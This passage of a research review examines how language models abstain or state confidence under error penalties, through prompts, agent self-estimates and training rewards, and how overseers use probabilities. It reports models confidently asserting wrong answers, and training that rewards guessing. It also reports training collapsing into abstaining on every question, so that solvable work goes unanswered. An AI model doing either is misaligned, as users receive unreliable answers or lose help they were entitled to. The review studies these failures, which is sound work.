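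On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten models' average stated confidence ranged from 51% to 94%. At penalties of 10 or more, their decisions were optimal given their stated confidence only 12% to 62% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also calculated how each model would score if software applied the rule to its stated confidence. Every model's score improved. GPT-5 mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. Because most answers were wrong, any rule that reduced the number of answers would have helped, so the improvement doesn't prove that stated confidence was good at picking out the right ones. Even with the rule, all ten models scored below 0, the score for never answering. Their stated confidence was much too high for such hard questions.

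*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found the same pattern in 11 models on school math, medical questions and graduate-level science. The models were tested with no penalty for wrong answers and with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points. They typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 10% wrong and the rest right averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better.

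### How both findings can be true

Kumaran and colleagues showed that abstention depends on confidence, but in the penalty experiments, raising the penalty for wrong answers didn't change the confidence level below which models abstain. A model that abstained only when its confidence was below 5% would be consistent with both findings. Its confidence would perfectly predict when it abstained, but it would answer a question at 30% confidence even if the penalty for a mistake were 100 points.

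GPT-4o's abstentions changed when the prompt named a confidence threshold, so its threshold isn't fixed. The models fail to work out the threshold from the penalty for wrong answers. The arithmetic is unlikely to be the reason, because λ ÷ (1 + λ) is easier than many of the school math problems these models solve. Mohamadi and colleagues blame training that rewards correct answers and treats abstentions no better than mistakes. They propose changing the rewards, which the next section examines.

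The experiments also differed in their prompts and in how the models answered. Kumaran and colleagues' prompt encouraged caution and offered abstention as a numbered option. Most of their models answered immediately with a single digit, while many of the models in the penalty experiments reasoned at length first. Model age alone doesn't explain the different results, because both experiments included versions of Qwen3-Next. The version that answered directly abstained often in Kumaran and colleagues' second phase, while the reasoning version rarely abstained under Wang and colleagues' penalties. Neither group tried the other's prompts, so it is unclear how much of the difference in abstention comes from the wording.

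The wording is itself a problem for an overseer because the prompt did not state the 77% threshold, which the researchers could only estimate from a thousand answers. An insurer that deployed GPT-4o with a similar instruction would have an abstention zone without knowing its boundary.

### What a better prompt can achieve

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to improve abstention by changing only the prompt. Their prompt asks the model to state its confidence, tells it how each outcome is scored, and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and an abstention earns 0.4. Under this scoring, a model should answer only if it is more than 70% confident.

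They tested it on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure ones. In each table cell, the first figure is coverage and the second is the share of given answers that were wrong. The last column shows the result of ranking answers by stated confidence and keeping as many as the full prompt did.

| Model | No special instruction | Told it may say "I don't know" | Full prompt | Cut-off on stated confidence |
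|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97%, 53.3% | 29%, 22.0% | 56%, 35.5% | 56%, 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9%, 44.4% | 70%, 32.5% | 71%, 32.2% | 71%, 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96%, 68.3% | 0.2%, 12.1% | 45%, 51.5% | 45%, 57.1% |

The full prompt made GPT-5 mini withhold 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and keep 81% of those it would have got right. So prompting can produce a useful abstention zone, but more than a third of the answers the model still gave were wrong, which is too many for most purposes. The cut-off on stated confidence did slightly better than the prompt for GPT-5 mini and worse for Llama.

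When the prompt simply permitted "I don't know", Gemini still answered 70% of the questions, while Llama answered almost none. A developer who switches models but keeps the prompt could therefore get a very different abstention zone.

Zong and colleagues also tested extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini. With the standard payoffs, 41.8% of the answers it gave were wrong. When the penalty for a wrong answer was raised from 1 to 100, the model should have answered only when it was more than 99% confident, but 42.5% of its answers were still wrong. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 reduced the figure to 28.5%.

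Even then, GPT-5 mini did not maximize its points. If abstaining earns 40 points and a correct answer earns 1, the best policy is never to answer, but the model still gave about two-thirds of the answers it would have got right. Announcing payoffs can encourage a model to abstain, but an overseer can't use them to set an exact confidence threshold for answering.

### Agents working on long tasks

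Because an agent's work may take many steps, the relevant confidence is the estimated chance that the whole task succeeds. A software team might automatically accept an agent's code when this estimate is high and send the rest to a person. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well this would work on 100 programming tasks. For each task, a separate run of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code.

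| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were badly overconfident, and their estimates barely separated successes from failures. Seeing the finished code didn't improve the estimates and may have made them worse, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the reviewing model's confidence. In one case, the estimated chance of success rose from 45% before the work to 82% after it, but the code failed.

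Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% three-quarters of the way through, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. A rule that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would have interrupted tasks that were going to succeed as well as those that were going to fail.

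The standard review gave 72% of failures a rating of 70% or higher, so a team that accepted everything rated that highly would have let most of the faulty code through. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced this share to 45%, at more than twice the cost. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, this instruction lowered the ratings of good and bad code about equally. A simple statistical correction improved calibration more, reducing expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.01. But because the ratings barely distinguished good code from bad, the corrected estimates would be close to 35% for most tasks, and the team could not use them, or labels computed from them, to decide which code to check.

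Records of past work can supply some of the missing information. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores each completed task with the confidence the model stated, whether it succeeded, and a lesson the model wrote afterwards. For a new task, the system finds 50 similar ones on which the model stated similar confidence and calculates the share that succeeded. If the model had said about 90% on those tasks but only 30 succeeded, the share would be 60%. The system then shows the model these records, asks for a revised estimate, and averages that estimate with the success rate.

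The researchers tested four models on nine sets of tasks, including programming and other agent work. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the method separated successes from failures at least as well as agreement among ten sampled answers did, while generating only one answer. On agent tasks, abstaining on the tenth of tasks with the lowest confidence raised the success rate on the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points. That is close to the limit, since an agent that succeeds 80% of the time can gain at most 8.9 points by skipping a tenth of its tasks.

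The method needs past tasks with known outcomes, and an insurer's first claim for a delivery drone would have no close match. When there are few similar records, the estimate moves closer to the model's average success rate at that level of confidence. Zhang and colleagues also found that one model can often use another's records, but not where the two make different mistakes. Here again, software decides when to abstain by applying a cut-off to a probability, which supports keeping the probability available even if the user sees only a label.

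### Frontier models in late 2026

The newest models answer more factual questions correctly, but they differ greatly in how often they abstain on the rest instead of answering wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests them on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score, which runs from −100 to 100, adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores abstentions. When the test first appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best frontier models scored only slightly above 0. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67.

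The published figures also give the approximate shares of wrong and open answers:

| Model and time of result | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, around the end of 2025 | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, before the October 2026 revision | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, late 2026, revised test | 79% | 12% | 9% |

The Gemini figures come from DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and the Fable 5.1 figures from an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The October revision removed questions that had become too easy, so Fable 5.2's improvement is probably larger than it looks. Fable 5.2 abstained on about the same share of questions as Fable 5.1, and its errors fell mainly because it answered more questions correctly. When it didn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong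 answer more than half the time instead of abstaining.

On the same late-2026 leaderboard, two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions they didn't get right, compared with 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, because a model that never answered would score 0%. Nor is it evidence that a model abstains well without special training, since the leaderboard has no information on how developers trained it.

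Which model is best depends on the penalty. If the test deducted ten points for a wrong answer instead of one, Fable 5.2 would average 0.79 − 1.2 = −0.41 points per question, and its users would do better without it. A model with Gemini 4's 4% rate would stay above zero even if it got only a third of the questions right. Because the test uses only one penalty, it can't show whether either model would abstain more if the penalty were larger.

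Progress on abstention has also been uneven between releases. In June 2026, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 had the best net score on the test but ranked 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know the right one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more correct and more wrong answers, and its net score was about the same.

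Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5, a model from the summer of 2026, confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A user who read only the answer would have had no reason to check it.

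## Training models to abstain or to state a probability

Prompts alone rarely get a language model to match its abstentions to the stakes, so developers have tried changing its training. They can reward the model for abstaining when it should, or for stating an accurate probability and leaving software or the overseer to decide how to act on it. The third premise of the argument for zones is that developers can train models to place the zones reliably.

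### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Much of a chatbot's later training is *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers to each question, a program or another model grades them, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When a program can check the answers, a common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has learned only the month of somebody's birthday, it has about a 3% chance of guessing the day, so its average reward is about 0.03 if it guesses and 0 if it abstains.

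Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that when wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is. They also found that nine of ten popular language model tests give no credit for abstaining. Developers use these tests to choose between models, so guessing is still rewarded even if a particular training run doesn't reward it.

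More training data would not remove the need to abstain. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained only to predict text will make up some answers about facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of how accuracy scores mislead. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer mistakes, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

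### Stating a confidence target in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question. The rule includes a *confidence target*, and the model should answer only if its probability of being right exceeds that target. The target also determines the penalty for a wrong answer.

The scoring is the same as in the previous section's penalty experiments, so a model that loses λ points for a wrong answer should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's rule with the loss from abstaining set to 1/(1 + λ) of the loss from an error. A target confidence threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t).

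| Error penalty λ | Confidence target | Average points for answering at 80% confidence | Best choice at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 | answer |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 | abstain |

A test can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. For example, giving full credit for a correct answer, 75% for an abstention and none for a mistake has the same effect as a penalty of 3.

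Kalai and colleagues call a model *behaviorally calibrated* if it answers when its chance of being right exceeds the stated target and abstains otherwise. An auditor can test for this by comparing accuracy and error rates at different targets. This partly addresses the concern that an auditor has no probability to examine when a model is trained to produce only labels.

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a simple remedy for invented answers, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. When the questions didn't state a scoring rule, the remedy reduced mistakes but also lowered every model's accuracy, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who ranked models by accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions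 stated the rule, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

The four models abstained more as the stated stakes rose, but still too little. Without the remedy, all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. Users seldom state a confidence threshold in real requests, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so someone else would usually have to choose it.

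### One penalty for each model

The simplest way to train abstention is to build a single error penalty into the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) describes one such method, TruthRL, which uses a penalty of 1. A model trained this way should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each of several penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. The table shows their results for a four-billion-parameter model on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions.

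| Penalty in training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers while losing only one correct answer per hundred problems. Further reductions in wrong answers lost many more correct ones. Compared with the model trained at a penalty of 5, the one trained at 10 made about 2.5 fewer mistakes per hundred problems but also gave 19 fewer correct answers. That tradeoff is worthwhile only to someone who considers a mistake at least 7.6 times as bad as a correct answer is good.

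The models tended to abstain on harder problems. The model trained at a penalty of 1 usually abstained on 154 problems, and the model trained without a penalty got only 34% of its attempts at those problems right. At a penalty of 10, the abstention zone grew to 878 problems, and the unpenalized model got 75% of its attempts at them right. Abstaining was still the better choice at that penalty, because 75% is well below the required 91%. But an overseer who received those 878 problems would mostly be reviewing problems that an AI could have solved.

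These models suit only users for whom a mistake is about as bad as the penalty used in training. When a wrong answer loses 10 points, the model trained with that penalty averages 0.39 points per problem, and the model trained without a penalty averages −0.20. When wrong answers lose nothing, the first model averages 0.64 and the second 0.89. An organization therefore has to switch models if mistakes become more or less harmful to it, whereas with good probabilities it could just move the threshold for answering.

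### When training collapses into abstention

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. Penalties of 1 to 5 cut wrong answers from about 15% to below 2%. With these penalties, the model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. At a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

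The collapse was a failure of training, because a better policy was available. With a penalty of 20 points per mistake, the model trained at a penalty of 10 scores an average of 0.56 points per puzzle, while a model that never answers scores 0. The collapse probably happens because the model makes so many mistakes early in training that abstaining looks better for every puzzle. Once all its attempts are abstentions, they all earn the same reward, and training has no successful answer to reinforce. The model trained at a penalty of 10 nearly collapsed too. It abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but its abstention rate on them fell to about 10% by step 300.

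Near-total abstention can also be correct. On medical exam questions, a model trained at a penalty of 10 abstained 99.6% of the time. Answering at that penalty requires 91% confidence, and none of the medical models exceeded 87% accuracy on the exam questions they answered. An overseer who sees only "I don't know" can't tell whether the training failed or the questions are too hard. The developer can check whether a model trained at a lower penalty would score higher.

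Whether a model abstains may also depend partly on chance. When the puzzle model trained at a penalty of 1 abstained, Mohamadi and colleagues asked it the same question again, up to 64 attempts. The share of puzzles left unanswered fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. For every hundred puzzles, this added about 15 correct answers and four wrong ones. Many of the original abstentions therefore depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to follow.

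The reasons the models gave for abstaining were not very informative either. In a sample of 44 abstentions, 59% cited time or effort, such as the puzzle taking too long. The prompt had told the models to abstain if they could not finish within a length limit. Such an abstention may mean that the model needs more time, which calls for a different response than if it cannot solve the puzzle.

When one model abstained, passing the question to a less cautious model helped only a little. On MATH, the researchers tried the models in order from a penalty of 10 down to 1 and took the first answer given. This produced 88.5% correct and 6.9% wrong answers, close to what the model trained at a penalty of 1 achieved alone. Adding the unpenalized model at the end raised correct answers to 90.0% and wrong answers to 10.0%, and left almost no questions unanswered.

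### Rewarding an accurate probability

The main alternative is to train a model to state its confidence along with its answer. Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), combines a reward for being correct with the Brier score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give the formula. A model that states confidence q receives:

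- 1 − (1 − q)² if its answer is correct
- −q² if its answer is wrong

If a model states a probability q of being right and its true chance is c, its average reward is 2cq − q², which is highest when q equals c. A model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.27 if it states 30% or 90%. When the model states its true chance, its average reward is c², so answering correctly more often also increases its reward.

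This reward is closely related to the one for abstention. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives RLCR's formula by averaging the rewards, on a common scale, that the same answer would earn at every confidence target from 0 to 100%. A model that states 60% is treated as having answered at every target up to 60% and abstained at every higher one. Training a model to state a probability is therefore like training it for every target at once, with equal weight on each.

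A developer can also weight the targets unequally. Wu and colleagues derive another reward that gives more weight to targets near 0 and 100% and penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A developer who trains for probabilities therefore still chooses which errors matter most, but doesn't have to commit every user to one threshold.

Calibration may carry over to subjects not covered in training. Wu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on short factual questions. Its calibration error was about the same as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

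### Rewards that make giving up worthwhile

Training a model to state probabilities can also produce useless answers with perfectly calibrated confidence. Tan and colleagues tested the Brier score without the extra reward for a correct answer. Under that rule, the highest possible reward is 0, and a model can earn it by giving an answer sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

A three-billion-parameter model got less than 0.1% of questions right on every test when trained with this reward or with a logarithmic reward that also scored only confidence. With ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, the model's accuracy ranged from 21% to 95%, depending on the test and its difficulty. Tan and colleagues report that models trained with flawed rewards may respond "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which amounts to abstaining.

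A smaller change to the formula can have a similar effect. If a developer keeps the reward of 1 for a correct answer but doubles the Brier penalty, the average reward for accurately stating a confidence of c becomes c × (2c − 1), which is negative whenever c is below 50%. Giving up still earns 0, so this reward contains a hidden abstention threshold at 50%.

The same model's accuracy under this reward fell mostly on difficult questions. On a set of questions with some of the source material removed, accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hardest group and from 63% to 53% on the easiest. On one set of math problems, it fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty. The formula doesn't explain that drop, because the model could normally solve about half of the easy problems. The model may have failed in the same way as the puzzle model that abstained on everything.

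RLCR's own formula avoids this incentive, and on both question-answering sets the model trained with it was about as accurate as the one trained only to be correct. Tan and colleagues prove which rewards avoid it, so developers can check a formula before using it. Reinforced Hesitation offers no comparable way to check when a large penalty will cause a collapse.

### Letting the user set the target

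A model that followed any confidence target in the prompt would avoid the main drawback of fixed penalties. The cautious insurer could set the target at 95% and a less cautious one could set it at 70%, with no need to train a separate model for each.

Wu and colleagues tried to train such a model with a method they call Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT). They drew a random target for each training question, stated it in the prompt, and set the error penalty to match. The model's abstention rate hardly responded to the target. It even abstained too often at a target of 0, where it should always have answered. The researchers concluded that training on so many targets at once was too noisy.

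Mohamadi and colleagues had a little more success. They trained one model on five penalties, from 0 to 10, and stated the penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose by eight percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across their separately trained models.

He and colleagues trace ERT's failure to a step in the standard training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO collects several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewards. The quotient determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer.

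Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question, of which six are right and two are wrong:

| Target | Reward: right / wrong | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 / −1 | 0.5 / −1.5 | 0.58 / −1.73 |
| 90% | 1 / −9 | 2.5 / −7.5 | 0.58 / −1.73 |

The division makes the two rows identical, so a mistake has the same effect on the model at both targets. This happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome, such as right answers and abstentions. After the division, the target still affects the size of the rewards only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on.

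Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets (RLEC), omits the division. Without it, a few questions with high targets can dominate training, because a wrong answer loses nine points at a 90% target and 99 at a 99% target. RLEC therefore gradually shrinks the rewards and penalties for high targets during training. By the end, a correct answer at target t earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. The best decision stays the same because the method multiplies every reward and penalty at a given target by the same number.

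When He and colleagues restored the division, the model again behaved almost identically at every target. But the division can't fully explain earlier failures, because Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of the training method that omits it and their model still responded weakly to the stated penalty. The two studies also used different models and training questions, and neither group tested its method in the other's setting.

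### How closely the model follows the target

He and colleagues tested RLEC on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and factual knowledge. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a four-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its average accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The models trained with ERT and TruthRL hardly changed.

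If the model had followed the rule perfectly, every answer it gave would have had more than a 90% chance of being right. Its accuracy was 81%, so a user who asked for 90% would have received nearly twice as many wrong answers as the target allows.

The size of the shortfall depended on the subject. On school math, the model met every target. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, its accuracy fell short by an average of 38 percentage points across the ten targets, which ranged from 0 to 90%. A model that got every answer wrong would have fallen short by 45 points. A version with 30 billion parameters fell short by 37. The same instruction can therefore produce a dependable abstention zone for one kind of question and a nearly worthless one for another, and the user has no sign of which it is.

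Where RLEC worked, it gave fine control over abstention. On competition math, the abstention rate rose steadily as the researchers increased the target in steps of one percentage point. The RLCR model they trained for comparison stated its confidence only in multiples of 10%, so any cut-off between 80% and 90% would have had the same effect.

A user could try to recover a rough probability from RLEC by asking the same question at several targets and noting where the model stops answering. This would require extra queries, and the model might not switch consistently between answering and abstaining on a single question. He et al. estimated confidence this way only for whole sets of questions.

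### Trained abstention against a cut-off on probabilities

Trained abstention did better in a comparison on MATH, especially when the penalty for mistakes was very high. Mohamadi and colleagues trained an RLCR model and used software to withhold every answer whose stated confidence was below λ ÷ (1 + λ). They compared it with the Reinforced Hesitation model trained at the same penalty. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of problems answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered, except in the last column, which gives the difference in score per hundred problems.

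| Penalty | RLCR with a cut-off | Reinforced Hesitation | Advantage of trained abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.3 / 7.4 / 5.3 | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.2 | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 | 4.4 points |
| 5 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.3 | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 42.7 / 2.6 / 54.7 | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4 | 18.6 points |

Part of the large gap at a penalty of 10 comes from the choice of cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 83% to 91% made the software withhold another 41% of the answers. About 92% of those answers were correct, slightly more than the 91% needed to justify answering at this penalty. Many of them probably had a stated confidence of 90%, just below the cut-off. A developer who checked the stated confidences against past results could have kept the cut-off at 83%. The RLCR model would then have scored about 23 points per hundred problems instead of 17, still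 behind Reinforced Hesitation's 35.

That advantage required training a separate model for each penalty, while RLCR used one model for all of them. The researchers also chose the best version of each model on the same problems they used to compare the models, so the scores may be somewhat too high for both methods.

The results for RLEC and RLCR are closer. He and colleagues gave each correct answer 1 − t points and each wrong one −t, then averaged the scores over the ten targets. On a model with four billion parameters, RLCR scored higher, 0.235 against 0.214. On one with 30 billion, RLEC scored higher, 0.261 against 0.236, although RLCR still scored higher on four of the eight sets of questions. RLEC's lead came mainly from factual recall. On SimpleQA Verified, RLEC scored −0.13 and RLCR scored −0.31, so both would have scored higher by never answering, which scores 0.

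At equal coverage, the two larger models had similar error rates. RLEC's advantage therefore seems to come from abstaining more often when the target is high, rather than from better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. He and colleagues applied the targets to RLCR's stated confidence without correcting it first. Correcting it based on past results might remove much of the difference.

One of their measures may make RLCR look worse than it was. The smaller RLCR model fell short of its targets by an average of 9.0 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for RLEC. But its shortfall was exactly 9.0 points on four of the eight sets, including school math, where it got 93% right when it answered everything. The measure would produce this figure if the model never stated 90% confidence and its lack of answers was counted as 0% accuracy at that target. If so, the model abstained at that target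 and gave no wrong answers.

### Training a separate judge of the answers

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second component to decide which of the model's answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model.

The separate component, called a selector, estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The system showed an answer only if this estimate exceeded the target. As a baseline, the researchers asked the original model whether its answer was true, converted its response into a calibrated probability, and applied the same targets. They tested targets of 65% and 85% on 2,000 trivia questions.

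The selector increased coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the error rate among the answers shown from 23.0% to 14.5%. Four versions of reinforcement learning, which trained the model itself to answer or abstain, produced no consistent gains. But the selector was trained on 2,000 questions, while each reinforcement-learning run used only 504 because of limited computing power. The result is evidence for the selector when computing power is limited, but it is little evidence of what longer training of the model could achieve.

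Terven and colleagues calibrated the selector on trivia and used the same calibration for a second set of questions. There, it did better than the baseline but still scored below a system that never answers. An insurer that adopted such a system would need to test it on its own insurance claims. Because the selector produces probabilities, the insurer could also correct those or change the threshold without retraining the model.

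### What the training experiments leave open

The evidence for the third premise comes from fairly small models, with at most 30 billion parameters, and from tasks that were mostly puzzles, math problems and factual questions that a program could grade. Within those limits, developers can train a useful abstention zone for one penalty chosen in advance. They have not shown that a model will reliably meet whatever target a user requests, or that trained zones are generally better than a cut-off on a well-corrected probability.

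Graders make mistakes even when answers can be checked. Mohamadi and colleagues found that 10% to 21% of the math answers they had counted as wrong differed from the reference answer only in notation. If training deducts 10 points for a wrong answer, such a mistake makes the model lose 10 points for a correct one, and the model may learn to be too cautious.

The problem is greater for tasks such as fraud detection. An insurer usually investigates only some claims, and a fraudulent claim that it pays without review may never be detected. A training program that treated every unchallenged payment as correct would reward the model for missing those frauds. Training a model to state probabilities has the same weakness, because calculating the Brier score also requires the true outcome.

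## How people use probabilities, and what categories lose

Even a well-calibrated probability is useful only if the overseer acts on it sensibly. The argument for zones assumes that overseers use probabilities badly. Replacing the numbers with labels would be justified only if overseers also did better with labels, by enough to make up for the information that labels leave out.

On the tough insurer's hundred claims, an ideal clerk who sees the probabilities keeps the total cost to 31, and one who sees only the cautious insurer's labels keeps it to 35. The difference of 4 comes from the information the labels leave out. Suppose a real clerk sees the probabilities but pays the ten claims at 30% without a review, because he thinks that probability of fraud is too low to worry about. His total rises to 33, which is still better than with the labels. If he also reviews the ten claims at 80% instead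 of stopping them, his total is 37, and he would do better with the labels. But this comparison assumes that he would follow the labels exactly, which people often don't do.

### Common mistakes with probabilities

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reviews decades of evidence that people reason poorly about chance. In one problem, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Most (72%) preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the researchers described the same options in terms of deaths, 78% preferred the gamble. An overseer who sees a review as a certain loss might likewise gamble on skipping it.

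People who repeatedly see a rare event fail to happen tend to treat it as less likely than it is. An investigator who has cleared 30 claims in a row may start to ignore a 5% probability of fraud, even if it is accurate.

Warnings without numbers don't solve these problems. LeClerc notes that 40% of residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed put as Hurricane Ike approached in 2008, although officials had warned of "certain death".

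### Learning to correct a biased number

People can learn to correct for an AI's badly calibrated confidence if they find out quickly when the AI was wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people played 50 rounds of a game. In each round, they watched colored dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which color had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgment was correct. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's confidence could help them judge. The AI was right half the time.

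| AI's stated confidence | Participants' accuracy in first ten rounds | Accuracy in last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

An ideal player would have been right 97% of the time. Even the "standard" confidence was not a calibrated probability. The distributions that Li and Steyvers used imply that when the AI displayed 60%, it was right about 96% of the time in the standard version and about 1% of the time in the version with inflated confidence. Participants therefore had to discover the displayed confidence above which the AI was usually right, which was about 50% in the standard version and 75% in the inflated one.

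Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If the AI states confidence c, the participant treats it as having a probability v of being right, where

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b measures the person's general trust in the AI, and w measures how strongly she responds to its confidence. With inflated confidence, the average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 over the 50 rounds, while w rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. A typical participant began by treating a stated 60% as about 70% and ended by treating it as about 32%, which was still far above the true 1% but low enough for the participant to reject the answer.

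The reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In the group that saw it, 44% of participants were right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. According to the model, those who failed to learn the reversal ended up ignoring the confidence altogether.

Many overseers get no such feedback. An employer who rejects a job applicant never sees how well she would have done. Overseers of a more accurate AI also have fewer errors to learn from. Participants in the game saw about 25 wrong answers in 50 rounds, but an AI that was right 95% of the time would make only two or three. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing. Without feedback, an overseer might remain barely better than chance, as the group with inflated confidence was at the start.

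The developer would then have to correct the number before the overseer sees it, and would still have to do so if the system gave labels instead. Labels would also prevent an overseer who did get feedback from learning to trust a stated 90% but not a stated 60%, because both would appear as "likely correct."

### What rounding costs a careful reader

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are sorted into categories, even if nobody misreads the categories. They used 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions were about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Friedman and colleagues divided the scale into bands, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, and recalculated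 the Brier scores. With three equal bands, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83%.

The table shows the average increase in the Brier score, where a higher score is worse. The official bands are the seven probability ranges that US intelligence agencies use for expressions such as "very unlikely". At both ends of the scale, they are narrower than the equal bands. The superforecasters are the top 2% of forecasters each year.

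| Forecasters | Seven official bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
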